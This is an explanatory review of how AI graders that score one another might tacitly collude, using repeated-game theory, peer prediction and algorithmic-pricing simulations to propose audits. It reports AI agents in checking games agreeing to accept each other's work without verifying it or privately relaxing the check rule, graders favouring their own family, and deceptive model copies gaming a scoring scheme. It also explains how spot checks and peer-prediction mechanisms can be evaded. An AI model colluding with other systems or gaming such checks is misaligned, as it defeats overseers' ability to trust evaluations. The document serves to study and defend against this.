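# Detecting tacit collusion among AI evaluators that grade one another

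## Models that grade one another, and what would count as tacit collusion

An AI grader is a model, usually a language model, that scores another model's work or decides whether to accept it. Researchers also call it a judge or an evaluator. Developers use graders to test and train AI systems because having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Usually one model does all the grading, but some evaluations use a panel. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well AI agents respond to a computer break-in, uses three models from three developers to score each agent's work on the same rubric, then averages the scores.

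Sometimes two models grade each other, and they might both come to grade leniently without agreeing to. Economists call this kind of behavior tacit collusion. They have long studied it among firms that set prices, and many of the methods for detecting it come from that work.

### Where grading is mutual

Leagues are the most visible case. Every model in a league answers the same questions and grades the others' answers, and the grades it receives set its rank. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, ran a league of 12 models. Each wrote 35 questions, and the models gave one another 55,440 grades, excluding self-grades. Such a league can produce a sensible ranking. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark with known answers, peer grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the models' accuracy, compared with 0.54 for self-grades. Other leagues use slightly different rules. In *LLMs Judge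 Themselves* (2025), each model ranks all the anonymised answers, including its own.

Two agents can also check each other's work over a long job. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game that Shi and colleagues devised earlier that year. In each of ten episodes, both agents solve a task, exchange short messages, and accept or reject the other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving the complete log of what its partner did. But the logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters and the messages can carry only about 1,000, so the rule permits only rejection. The reward favors accepting, because the pair earns ten points for each verdict that matches whether the work is correct, and it is correct about 87% of the time. Over the episodes, the agents come to accept each other's work without checking it.

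In the remaining arrangement, models are trained on the grades they give one another. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel* (Hernandez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained three models that answer questions about images. The models answered questions that had no answer key and scored one another's answers for qualities such as correctness and coherence. The averaged scores determined the best and worst answer to each question, and training pushed all three models towards the best. This raised the average score on fifteen benchmarks from 48% to 57%. In *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), two models at a time from a pool of ten competed to answer a prompt, and the other eight graded the result. A model that won these contests gained more weight as a grader in later ones. In both methods, a lenient grade becomes part of what the models learn from.

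Designers of such schemes know that collusion could be a problem. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes scoring models against one another so that a model is worse off if it deceives alone, but its theorems do not cover collusion among several participants.

### The League of LLMs

*League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a good study to examine closely because it includes the complete table of mutual grades. Eight well-known models from early 2025 took turns writing a hard question and a reference answer. The other seven answered it, and then every model graded all the answers except its own, with access to the reference answer. In mathematics, the graders ranked the answers, and each rank earned points, from 6 for the best to 0 for the worst. In programming, they gave marks out of 100. Five runs of eight questions produced 1,960 grades in each subject.

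The table below shows the average programming grades, rounded to whole marks. Each row is a grader, each column is a model whose programs it graded, and each cell averages 35 grades. The columns are in the same order as the rows, with shortened names.

| Grader | Gemini | o3-mini | R1 | GPT-4.1 | o1 | V3 | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 80 | 72 | 69 | 78 | 61 | 56 | 46 |
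| o3-mini | 93 | – | 77 | 81 | 79 | 66 | 61 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 66 | – | 61 | 67 | 57 | 48 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 85 | 85 | – | 79 | 68 | 57 | 57 |
| o1 | 90 | 79 | 74 | 76 | – | 65 | 65 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 72 | – | 62 | 63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 86 | 78 | 86 | 81 | 75 | – | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 88 | 81 | 79 | 81 | 78 | 80 | 73 | – |
| *Average received* | 90 | 80 | 78 | 77 | 76 | 67 | 60 | 56 |

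Each column shows the grades that different models gave the same work. GPT-4.1's programs earned 61 from DeepSeek-R1 and 86 from Claude, so a grade of 86 means little unless we know which model gave it. The graders do agree on some things; for example, all seven models other than Gemini ranked Gemini first.

The grades in the bottom right-hand corner are more curious. Claude's programs got their highest grade, 73, from Qwen, and Qwen's got theirs, 67, from Claude. This may be because both models were poor at spotting bugs, not because they had a deal, since they were the most generous graders overall and their own programs got the lowest grades. They also seem to have had no way to respond to each other, because Guo and colleagues ran the models in independent contexts, which should mean that no grader had a record of the grades it had received.

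### Leniency and collusion

Leniency is the amount by which a grade exceeds what the work deserves by an outside standard. If grader A gives model B's work a score s(A,B), and the work deserves t(B), then A's leniency towards B is

L(A,B) = s(A,B) − t(B).

Two graders show mutual leniency when L(A,B) and L(B,A) are both above zero. (With more than two, each must be lenient towards the others.)

The term t(B) is difficult to obtain because someone other than the graders has to supply it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which catalogues failures of automated grading, reports that leniency was visible only in the one set of tests where a grader and a human expert had both scored the same code. The League of LLMs table has no such expert scores, but it can be used to calculate generosity, which Margalit and colleagues define as the average grade that a grader gives to all the others.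 A grader that is generous by this measure may only be less harsh than the other graders.

Collusion is a joint departure from honest grading (or, among firms, from competitive pricing), so mutual leniency alone is not enough. Explicit collusion arises from an agreement the parties communicate, whereas tacit collusion arises without one and is sustained by how each party responds to the other.

One can often check the record for an agreement. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran the same checking game with three newer models and sorted 45 pairs by how their mutual acceptance began. Nine pairs had agreed openly. In one of them, an agent wrote to its partner, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". The other 36 had no such agreement, and Cahyono classed them as cases where an agent privately relaxed the rule. Luo and colleagues give an example of this from their own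 runs, in which an agent wrote in a note to itself, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing".

The lack of an agreement does not by itself make those 36 cases tacit collusion. Economists define collusion by the parties' strategies, not by the outcome. A strategy is a full plan of what a party would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. In one example, a firm charges a high price as long as every rival has done so, and drops to the competitive price once any rival has undercut. If all firms follow this plan, the threat of punishment keeps them from undercutting, so the punishment never happens and an outsider sees only steady high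 prices.

High prices can also arise without such a plan. Harrington's example is a group of firms that lobby the government for a price floor. The grading equivalent would be a rubric that forbids any mark below 80, which would make every grade high without any collusion. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that simple pricing algorithms can also lock in high prices just because they never tried undercutting and so never learned that it pays. They borrow the term "spurious" for this, as opposed to the "genuine" collusion that rewards and punishments sustain. Two graders could get stuck on high grades in the same way if neither had ever tried a strict one.

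The definition also gives some reason to doubt that "collusion" is the right word for the checking game. Luo and colleagues and Cahyono both judge collusion by outcome, calling an episode collusive when both agents accept without the log. But the partner's work is correct 87% of the time, so accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3, whatever verdict the partner gives. An agent that maximises this reward would accept even if its partner always rejected its work. Since nothing has to enforce the pattern, it need not be collusion in Harrington's sense, though it is just as bad for anyone who relies on the checks.

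### Four explanations for the same grades

Suppose two graders, A and B, mark each other's code every week, and each gives the other about 90 out of 100. At least four explanations fit those grades.

The least interesting possibility is general leniency. A and B each give about 90 to nearly everything they read, whoever wrote it, when an expert would have given 75. Graders can become lenient in this way without a partner. In *Context Over Content* (2026), three grader models became more lenient, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on average, when the prompt signalled that the verdict had consequences. It is also common for some graders to be more lenient than others. The three graders in *SecRespond* differed mainly in how strict they were, not in which models they favoured.

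The favour can also run one way. For example, A's code is worth 90 and B grades it correctly, while B's code is worth 75 but A gives it 90 because A tends to mark up B's style. A would keep doing this even if B started failing everything A wrote. Models may favour others in their own family in this way. The three OpenAI models in the League of LLMs gave one another nine marks more than they gave outsiders, though Guo and colleagues note that part of the gap may reflect how capable those models were.

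With shared error, both graders apply their standards faithfully and both are wrong. Suppose A and B learned from the same body of code, in which an unsafe way of storing passwords is common. Both use it and neither marks it down, so each gives 90 to work that deserves 75. This is why *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating agreement between a grader and the model it grades as independent verification. Margalit and colleagues similarly read the average correlation of 0.61 between pairs of graders in their league as a sign of consistency, not correctness, because graders that agree may share training data or systematic errors.

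That leaves collusion. Here A and B would each give the other's code 75 if they were marking a stranger's. Instead, each gives 90 as long as it received 90 the week before. One week B gives 75. A responds with 60 for the next two weeks, and B loses its place in the ranking. B goes back to 90, and so does A. (Whether a plan like this pays depends on the stakes and on how often the two will meet again.)

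If B began grading A strictly, the grades A gives B would fall under collusion but stay the same under generosity, one-sided favour or shared error. Grades from a period when neither grader turns strict therefore cannot distinguish collusion from the other explanations. A fall alone would not prove collusion, because A might only be reciprocating, returning good treatment for good and bad for bad, without lowering B's grades enough to deter B from being strict. A's response counts as enforcement only if it leaves B worse off than if B had stayed lenient. The explanations can also occur together, since two graders with the same blind spot may also go easy on each other.

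### Courts and operators

Competition law draws the line at a different point. In the United States, as Harrington explains, courts read Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal cartel statute, as a ban on agreements to limit competition. Rivals that keep prices high merely by watching one another do not break it; in Judge Richard Posner's words, "it just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete". European law reaches somewhat further. According to MLex, an EU official has said that enforcers need not prove an agreement if they can show "concerted" practices or an exchange of sensitive information. Fisher (2026), in *New Technologies, Old Assumptions*, argues that American courts should revive tacit agreement as a ground for liability. Much of the difficulty is getting evidence. Courts cannot observe a human manager's strategy, so they look for communication between firms instead.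 With software, as Harrington points out in *Collusion and Autonomous Pricing Agents*, the algorithm contains the pricing strategy. An operator of AI graders is in a better position than a court, even though nobody can read a language model's strategy from its weights as one might read a short pricing rule. The operator sets the rules, so it can forbid mutual leniency however it arose and replace a grader without proving guilt. It can also run experiments, such as giving A a history in which B has just turned strict and checking what grade A gives next.

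## Theory: when going easy on each other pays

A lenient grade helps the model that receives it but usually not the grader. A self-interested grader therefore has no reason to be lenient unless its leniency affects the grades it receives later. Economists study this kind of problem with repeated games, and a simple one can show when mutual leniency can last without an agreement.

### The repeated grading game

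Suppose graders A and B mark each other's work once a week, and each can be honest or lenient. A lenient grade is worth g points to the model that receives it, perhaps because the model moves up a league. Giving one costs the grader l points, perhaps because a spot check might expose it or because it helps a rival overtake the grader. With g = 10 and l = 4, the points for one week are:

| | B is lenient | B is honest |
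|---|---|---|
| A is lenient | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −4, B gets 10 |
| A is honest | A gets 10, B gets −4 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

In a single week, honest grading is best. Whatever B does, A saves 4 points by being honest, and the same goes for B. Yet both would be better off if both were lenient, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. (The table leaves out grades below what the work deserves. In a league where only rank matters, marking a rival down would pay even better than honesty, so the operator has to deter unfairly low grades too.)

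Repetition changes the calculation. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a grader puts on next week's points compared with this week's. It is lower if the grader is impatient or if the two may never meet again. Suppose both graders follow a plan like the one in Harrington's pricing example, staying lenient until either has been honest and then grading honestly for good. Keeping to this pattern earns g − l every week, which adds up to (g − l)/(1 − δ). A grader that breaks it collects g once and nothing afterwards. Leniency therefore holds if

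(g − l)/(1 − δ) ≥ g, which simplifies to δ ≥ l/g.

In the example, the threshold is 0.4. At δ = 0.5, staying lenient is worth 12 points and breaking the pattern is worth 10. At δ = 0.3, staying lenient is worth only 8.6. So even two graders with a 40% chance of meeting again each week could stay lenient with each other.

An honest 75 is enough to punish a model used to getting 90, so nobody has to give unfairly low grades to enforce the pattern. The punishment can also be temporary. If the graders return to leniency after two weeks of honest grading, the threshold rises only to 0.46, but if they return after one week, it rises to 0.67. Unfairly low grades would be a stronger threat. If they took another 10 points a week from the victim, the threshold would fall to 0.2, but the punisher must be willing to give them, and a spot check could expose them as well as the lenient ones.

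Spot checks let the operator raise l. If the operator compares a share q of the grades with a trusted grade and fines a lenient grader F points, then l = qF. Checking one grade in five with a fine of 20 gives l = 4, and therefore the same threshold of 0.4. A pair with δ = 0.9 would stay lenient until qF passed 9. Reaching that level means checking 45% of grades with a fine of 20, or 9% with a fine of 100.

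Replacing any grader that fails a check also helps, because it shortens the time the pair can expect to stay together. Take q = 0.3 and F = 20, so that the threshold is 0.6. A pair with δ = 0.9 is well above it if the fine is the only penalty. If a failed check also ends the partnership, the pair survives each week of leniency with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. That cuts the effective discount factor to 0.44, which is below the threshold, so the pair can no longer sustain leniency.

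### What the game takes for granted

The argument needs graders that have a stake in their own grades, meet repeatedly, remember what happened, and can see who graded whom.

If a model has no stake in the grades it receives, g is zero and the others have nothing to threaten it with. A model can have a stake without wanting high grades. If training reinforces whatever led to high grades, a model could learn to return favours, but only if the training gives credit for how the model grades. The panel method of Hernandez and colleagues trains its models on the winning answers, so a model gets no direct credit for having graded the others leniently. The threat also matters only if leniency leaves the grader worse off, which it doesn't in the checking game.

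If the graders never meet again, they are back in the single week. The same can happen if they know when the last week is. Both will be honest in that week, so neither has anything to lose by being honest the week before, and the reasoning runs back to the start. (This unravelling is less certain if each grader is unsure what kind of partner it has.)

A grader can direct its response at a particular peer only if it remembers past grades and can identify both who gave them and whose work it is grading. If A cannot recall last week's grade, it cannot base this week's on it. If A sees only the average of seven grades, it may notice a drop without knowing who caused it. If the work is anonymous, A may know that B was strict but be unable to punish B because it cannot tell which work is B's.

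A stateless grader with nothing at stake, such as a model that scores one answer and keeps no record, cannot collude tacitly in this sense. If two such graders are lenient to each other, there must be another cause, such as a shared error. Their statelessness is worth checking, because a log of past grades in the prompt or training between rounds can serve as memory.

### Reviewers who trade reviews

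In *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, Xing and Brian (2026) apply similar reasoning to people. Large computer science conferences let reviewers bid for papers they want to review, and strangers on public social platforms now offer to bid on each other's papers and score them highly. This collusion is explicit, but the deals can't be enforced in court, so they need another form of enforcement, as tacit collusion does.

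In the model, a one-off deal always fails. Once a reviewer has a partner's paper, writing an inflated review takes effort and risks a sanction, while the review they get in return depends on the partner's separate decision. The reviewer therefore does better by reviewing honestly, however valuable a publication is. Both can foresee this, so neither bids, and nobody would post an offer.

Xing and Brian argue that repetition makes the deal sustainable. Authors always see the reviews of their own papers, major deadlines come every two or three months, and the recruitment group remembers who returned a favour. The deal holds when the discount factor is at least the loss from taking part divided by the gain, the same form as l/g. The loss includes the chance of detection times the sanction, like qF, plus the effort of writing a convincing review. Language models reduce that effort. In a simulated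 population, 68% of reviewers could sustain collusion when they wrote inflated reviews by hand, and 92% could with machine help.

They also simulated a whole conference, with 6,000 papers, 9,000 reviewers and an acceptance rate of 25%. Joining a colluding pair raised a paper's chance of acceptance from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain peaked at 4.8 percentage points in rings of four and fell in larger rings, since extra partners compete for the same three review slots and make the ring easier to detect. When 5% of reviewers colluded in the most sophisticated way, they pushed out 70 honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers barely changed because the papers that gained or lost a place were all close to the cutoff. No conference publishes its bids, so the simulation matches public statistics where it can and assumes other values, such as the size of the sanction.

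### When a low grade might be deserved

The simple game assumes that A can tell when B has stopped being lenient. In practice, A may not know how good its own work was. If B usually gives A 90 and this week gives 75, B may have started grading honestly, or A's work may have been worse than usual.

*Noncooperative collusion under imperfect price information* (Green and Porter, 1982; published in *Econometrica* in 1984) studies this problem in cartels. Each firm sees the market price but not what its rivals produce. A low price may mean that a rival has cheated by producing more, or only that demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below a trigger level, the firms compete for a while and then go back to colluding. If the rule works, no firm ever cheats, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The firms have to fight these wars because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

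The grading version predicts spells of honest grading between longer spells of leniency. Suppose both graders see all the grades, and any low grade triggers a set number of weeks of honest grading. Keep g = 10 and l = 4, and let δ = 0.9. Suppose a low grade turns up in 10% of weeks when both graders are lenient, and in 60% of weeks when one of them has secretly turned honest. One week of honest grading is then too short to deter a grader from secretly turning honest, but two weeks are enough. The pair would be lenient for about ten weeks at a time, followed by two honest weeks, even if neither ever secretly turned honest during a lenient spell.

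Noise makes collusion less rewarding. If secret honesty produced a low grade in only 30% of weeks, the punishment would have to last eight weeks, and the pair would spend close to half its time grading honestly. An auditor who sees these spells of honest grading has some reason to suspect collusion, but a run of difficult tasks or a model update could produce the same pattern.

The review traders have a similar problem. Bids are private, so a reviewer whose partner never gets the right paper can't tell whether the partner was unlucky or didn't bid. Xing and Brian consider a rule that ends the partnership after several misses in a row. The limit must be high enough to spare unlucky partners but low enough to deter cheating. Under normal assignment, colluders using the most effective bidding strategy could set it at three, four or five misses. If the conference randomised part of the assignment,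 they would need a limit of at least seven to allow for bad luck and at most five to deter cheating, so no limit would work. Randomisation makes a successful match less likely and also makes it harder for colluders to trust each other.

### Secrecy

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, had already argued that the main difficulty for a cartel is information. A member that secretly cuts its price earns more than one that keeps to the agreement, so the others have to find out. If the chance that some rival hears about one price cut is p, the chance that a rival hears about at least one of n cuts is

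1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01, it is 63% for 100 customers and above 99.99% for 1,000. A seller can therefore hide a few price cuts but not many. Similarly, B could grade a few of A's answers honestly without much risk, but A would probably notice if B graded hundreds honestly.

When members lack direct evidence, they have to look for patterns. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which you expect to lose 15 rounds out of 50. Losing 20 could easily be bad luck. Losing 400 out of 1,000 is the same rate, but it is almost seven standard deviations above the expected number for a fair die. AI graders can exchange thousands of grades in a day, so they could collect this kind of evidence much faster than firms that negotiate a few large contracts a year.

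Stigler predicted that collusion would work better against buyers who report prices fully. Governments, for example, often open sealed bids in public and announce who offered what. This protects against corruption, but it also immediately shows a cartel which member cut its price. Showing AI graders a complete table of mutual grades, with names, would help them collude in the same way. An operator can keep the table for its own audits and show each model only a delayed average.

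Stigler also expected a cartel that is bad at detecting cheating to set prices only a little above the competitive level, so that members are less tempted to cheat. Graders that can barely monitor each other might likewise inflate each other's grades by only a few points, which would be harder for an auditor to detect than grades of 90 for everything.

### Many possible outcomes

Passing the threshold does not mean that graders will collude. Two graders that are always honest are also in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. The folk theorem, a set of results, shows that almost any other pattern of behavior can also be an equilibrium if the players care enough about the future and each does better than it could guarantee itself alone.

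In the example, suppose A is lenient every week and B only four weeks in five. A then averages 4 points a week and B averages 6.8. Both do better than the 0 they would get from honest grading, so the threat of returning to it can sustain even this uneven arrangement. With patient enough graders, the threat would still work if B were lenient only half the time.

The theory thus identifies which patterns can last, but it doesn't predict which of them two graders will reach, or whether they can reach any without talking. It also gives an auditor no single pattern of grades to look for.

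### Paying graders to agree

Some schemes for keeping graders honest have too many equilibria as well. An operator without an answer key can still check whether two graders agree. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) turned this into a method called peer prediction. Each rater reports what it observed, the system uses that report to predict another rater's report, and the first rater earns more if the prediction is accurate. If the other raters are honest, a rater does best by being honest too.

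But there are other equilibria. The simplest version gives each grader one point when its verdict matches a partner's. Suppose 80% of the work is good and each grader judges 90% of it correctly, with independent mistakes. Honest graders then match 82% of the time, while graders that accept everything match every time and don't have to read anything. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, 2016) describes this kind of equilibrium, in which everyone reports the same fixed signal, and notes that honesty typically doesn't earn the highest reward.

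When graders earn points for agreeing, leniency needs no memory, second meeting or knowledge of who the partner is, unlike in the repeated game. A grader that turns strict immediately loses its agreement points, so the operator's own reward scheme sustains the leniency. Stateless graders would therefore be vulnerable too, if training had taught them to maximise agreement.

### Repairs and their limits

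In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) designed a scoring method to reward graders for both effort and honest reporting. It gives a point when two graders agree about the same piece of work and subtracts one when their verdicts on two unrelated pieces agree. Graders that accept everything now score 1 − 1 = 0. In the example above, honest graders agree about the same work 82% of the time and about unrelated work 62% of the time, so they score about 0.2 on average.

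This works for accept-or-reject verdicts, but less well for a scale, where a grader that gives a 4 may expect its partner to give a 4 or a 5. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, found that student grades on a large online course platform broke the condition the simple extension needs. Their solution is to compare how often each pair of grades occurs with how often it would occur by chance:

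Δ(i,j) = P(i,j) − P(i)P(j).

The mechanism then rewards every pair of grades with a positive Δ, even if the grades differ. No strategy earns a higher reward than honest grading, and any strategy that ignores the work earns a strictly lower one.

That guarantee still leaves room for leniency. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proved that, for a large class of mechanisms, graders can never earn strictly more by all being honest than by all relabeling the grades in the same way. For example, if graders never see work that deserves the top mark, they could all raise every grade by one step. The grades would carry as much information as before but would all be too high. To notice the shift, the operator needs some work whose correct grade it already knows.

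The guarantee also assumes that graders care about the grades they give only because of the payment they receive for them. Shnayder and colleagues say that this excludes a restaurant reviewer who wants to send the restaurant more customers. It also excludes mutual grading if a model's grades can affect its own rank or how its partner treats it later.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found a more basic problem. Graders can coordinate on an easily seen feature that has little to do with quality, such as length. Suppose half the answers are long, and both graders accept exactly those. They always agree when grading the same answer and agree half the time when grading unrelated answers, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them 0.5, more than twice what honest graders get in the example. Gao and colleagues proved that if careful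 reading takes effort, any mechanism that relies only on the graders' reports, without advance information about how those reports should be distributed, has some setting in which all the graders would prefer the shortcut.

Their remedy is to check some grades against a trusted one and pay a fixed amount for the rest. If reading carefully costs a grader 1 point, and a careful grade earns 5 points more than a careless one when checked, the operator has to check one grade in five. Surprisingly, adding peer prediction to the unchecked grades never reduces the number of checks needed, for any of the mechanisms they examined. With plain checks, each grader only has to find honesty worthwhile for itself. With peer prediction, the checks must also outweigh the reward for going along with a careless group. (For graders that also gain from leniency, the fine would have to cover that gain too, as in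 the repeated game.)

It is less clear whether people actually settle on the bad equilibria. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants reported honestly and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports.

### Peer prediction for language models

Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to language models. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have several models judge whether an answer is correct. They warn that rewarding plain agreement can lead to collusion, so they split the tasks into two halves and count how often each combination of verdicts from a pair of judges occurs in each half. This gives two 2 × 2 tables, and the reward is the product of their determinants. A judge that always says "correct" leaves a row of zeros in each table, so both determinants are zero and the judge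 earns no reward.

Chen and colleagues report that their method improves accuracy by over 10% over existing methods, and prove that honesty is each judge's best strategy under certain assumptions. But the objection about shortcuts still seems to apply. In the example with long answers, the determinant, calculated from proportions instead of counts, is about 0.25 when judges go by length and about 0.10 when they judge honestly. The method may be safer in practice than this suggests, because it starts from a model meant to be truthful and limits how far training can move it.

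*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) also treats evaluation as peer prediction and studies models that try to game the overseer. It uses one evaluation model to score all outputs, so the participants do not grade each other directly.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* includes a small test of what happens when several participants deceive at once. A separate model predicts one participant's answer, first alone and then after seeing another participant's answer. The second participant's score is how much its answer improves the prediction. In a group of four copies of the same model, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but deception scored better than honesty once at least two of the four were deceptive.

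A much smaller expert did better, still favouring honest answers when two of the four copies were deceptive, though the results were mixed with three. A weak expert relies more on the helper's answer, which may be why misleading help lowers the helper's score more. A copy also generally scored worse if it alone switched to deception, whatever the mix of the other three. The deceptive copies were following instructions in their prompts, so the experiment shows how well the scoring works against a deceptive group, but not whether models would form one on their own.

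## Simulated markets: what pricing algorithms learned

Theory shows that two graders could sustain mutual leniency, but not whether they would learn to do so without communicating. Economists have the same question about software that sets prices, and they have mostly studied it by simulation. They let learning algorithms set prices hundreds of thousands of times in an artificial market, then examine the result. Although they can read each algorithm's whole strategy, they disagree about whether the algorithms learn to collude.

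### How Q-learning works

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. The estimates form a table with one row per situation and one column per action. For a seller, the situation might be the prices both sellers charged last round, and the action is its next price.

Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm finds the row for the current situation.
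2. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random in order to learn about the others.
3. It receives a payoff and moves to a new situation.
4. It updates the estimate for the action it took and leaves every other estimate alone.

The update rule is

new Q(s,a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s,a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′,a′)].

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, π is the payoff and s′ is the new situation. The last term is the highest estimate in the new situation's row, multiplied by the discount factor δ. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

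In this example, α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, and the old estimate is 5. The seller earns 0.3 this round, and the best estimate in the new situation is 6. The value implied by this round is 0.3 + 0.95 × 6 = 6, so the estimate rises to 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 6 = 5.15.

A Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best strategy if it tries everything often enough, but two Q-learners setting prices against each other have no such guarantee, because each keeps changing the other's environment as it learns. Each seller's estimate of a price's value also reflects what its rival was doing when the seller last tried that price, and the estimate can stay wrong for as long as the seller avoids it.

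### Two sellers and fifteen prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. Two sellers with the same costs offer competing products, and each chooses among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Each remembers both prices from the last round, so it can face 225 situations and keeps 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

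The sellers begin by choosing at random. In the main version, the chance of a random choice falls to about 14% after 500,000 rounds and 2% after a million. The experiment has 1,000 sessions, and each ends once neither seller's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with an index of profits:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

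On a scale where 0 is the profit the sellers would earn at the competitive price and 1 is the profit they would earn at the monopoly price, they averaged 0.85. The average stayed roughly between 0.70 and 0.90 as the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. The sellers exchanged no messages and had no instruction to collude.

The result also depended on patience and memory, as the theory of collusion predicts. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the index fell to 0.16, and much of that remaining value could come from the gaps between the 15 prices. Sellers with no memory of past prices also priced almost competitively. Adding sellers weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

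Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had the sellers take turns setting prices instead of choosing simultaneously. They often settled on a collusive equilibrium when they had few prices to choose from, but with more prices they increasingly fell into cycles, undercutting each other little by little until one jumped back to a high price. These cycles were generally not an equilibrium, but they still kept average prices above the competitive level. Among AI evaluators, the equivalent would be grades that slide towards honesty and then jump back up, which an auditor looking for steady inflation might miss.

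### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't show that anything enforces them, so Calvano and colleagues forced a deviation. Once a pair of sellers had settled, the researchers made one cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. The rival kept following its learned strategy, and the first seller went back to its own from the next round.

When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival typically answered the cut by lowering its own price to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the deviating seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. This looks like the reward and punishment in Harrington's definition, and Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned genuine tacit collusion.

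They also considered a more mundane explanation, that the pair's prices simply drift back to their resting point after any disturbance. But they pointed out that after a small price cut, both sellers went even lower before recovering. That would be odd if prices were only settling back, but it makes sense as a punishment.

### High prices that nothing enforces

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) simulated a market in which sellers could not punish each other, because they had no memory and put no value on future profits. Each unit cost 2 to make, prices could go up to 10, and the cheaper seller won all the customers. The competitive price was just above 2.

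The result depended on which estimates the sellers updated. When each seller updated only the price it had just charged, as in Q-learning, the median final price over 100 simulations was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. When each seller also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's current price, all 100 simulations settled at 2.13 after only about 105 rounds.

In one of the simulations that ended with high prices, both sellers began with estimates of what each price would earn that were far too high. They tried one price after another, lowering their estimate for each when it earned less than expected. A seller that lost a round earned nothing, so it lowered its estimate for the price it had charged, even if that price would have done well against a different rival price. Eventually both charged 8.89 and shared the customers, for a profit of about 3.4 each. Charging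 slightly less would have won all the customers and earned nearly twice as much, but by then each seller's estimates for the lower prices had fallen too far for it to try them.

Asker and colleagues removed most of the problem by giving the sellers one simple assumption, that a higher price never brings more customers. The median price fell to 2.13, although the worst simulation still ended at 3.84.

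Banchio and Mantegazza describe a related mechanism they call spontaneous coupling. Chica and colleagues explain that when two sellers learn together and rarely explore, their estimates can develop matching errors that keep leading both sellers back to high prices. Here too, neither seller punishes the other for undercutting.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews how this dispute developed. Calvano and colleagues introduced the distinction between spurious and genuine collusion in a 2023 paper. They classified collusion among sellers with over-optimistic starting estimates as spurious. They counted their own 2020 results as genuine, because the rival responded to the forced price cut and because prices fell when the sellers became less patient.

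Others doubted that the forced price cut was enough to show collusion. Epivent and Lambin found that the same price war followed when they forced a seller to raise its price. Den Boer and colleagues showed that the drop and return in prices can come from strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes. Ruling this out requires checking every possible deviation, which they did for a market with only two prices.

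Eschenbaum and colleagues gave trained sellers new partners and switched learning off. On average, prices went back to the competitive level, which suggests that the sellers had adapted too closely to the partner they trained with. But high prices survived the change of partner when each seller remembered only its own last price, so new partners don't always solve the problem.

### An audit of 1,024 pairs

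Lopes de Moraes and De Losso combined these tests. They trained 1,024 pairs in the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, for two million rounds each, then froze the strategies. Their index works like Δ but uses prices instead of profits. It averaged 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

The forced price cut had the same effect as before. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their old pattern. But when the researchers raised one seller's price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price, to about 1.51, in 960 pairs. The rival's response therefore shows no sign of being aimed at undercutting specifically, though it could still be punishment, since a punishment strategy may respond to any departure from the pattern.

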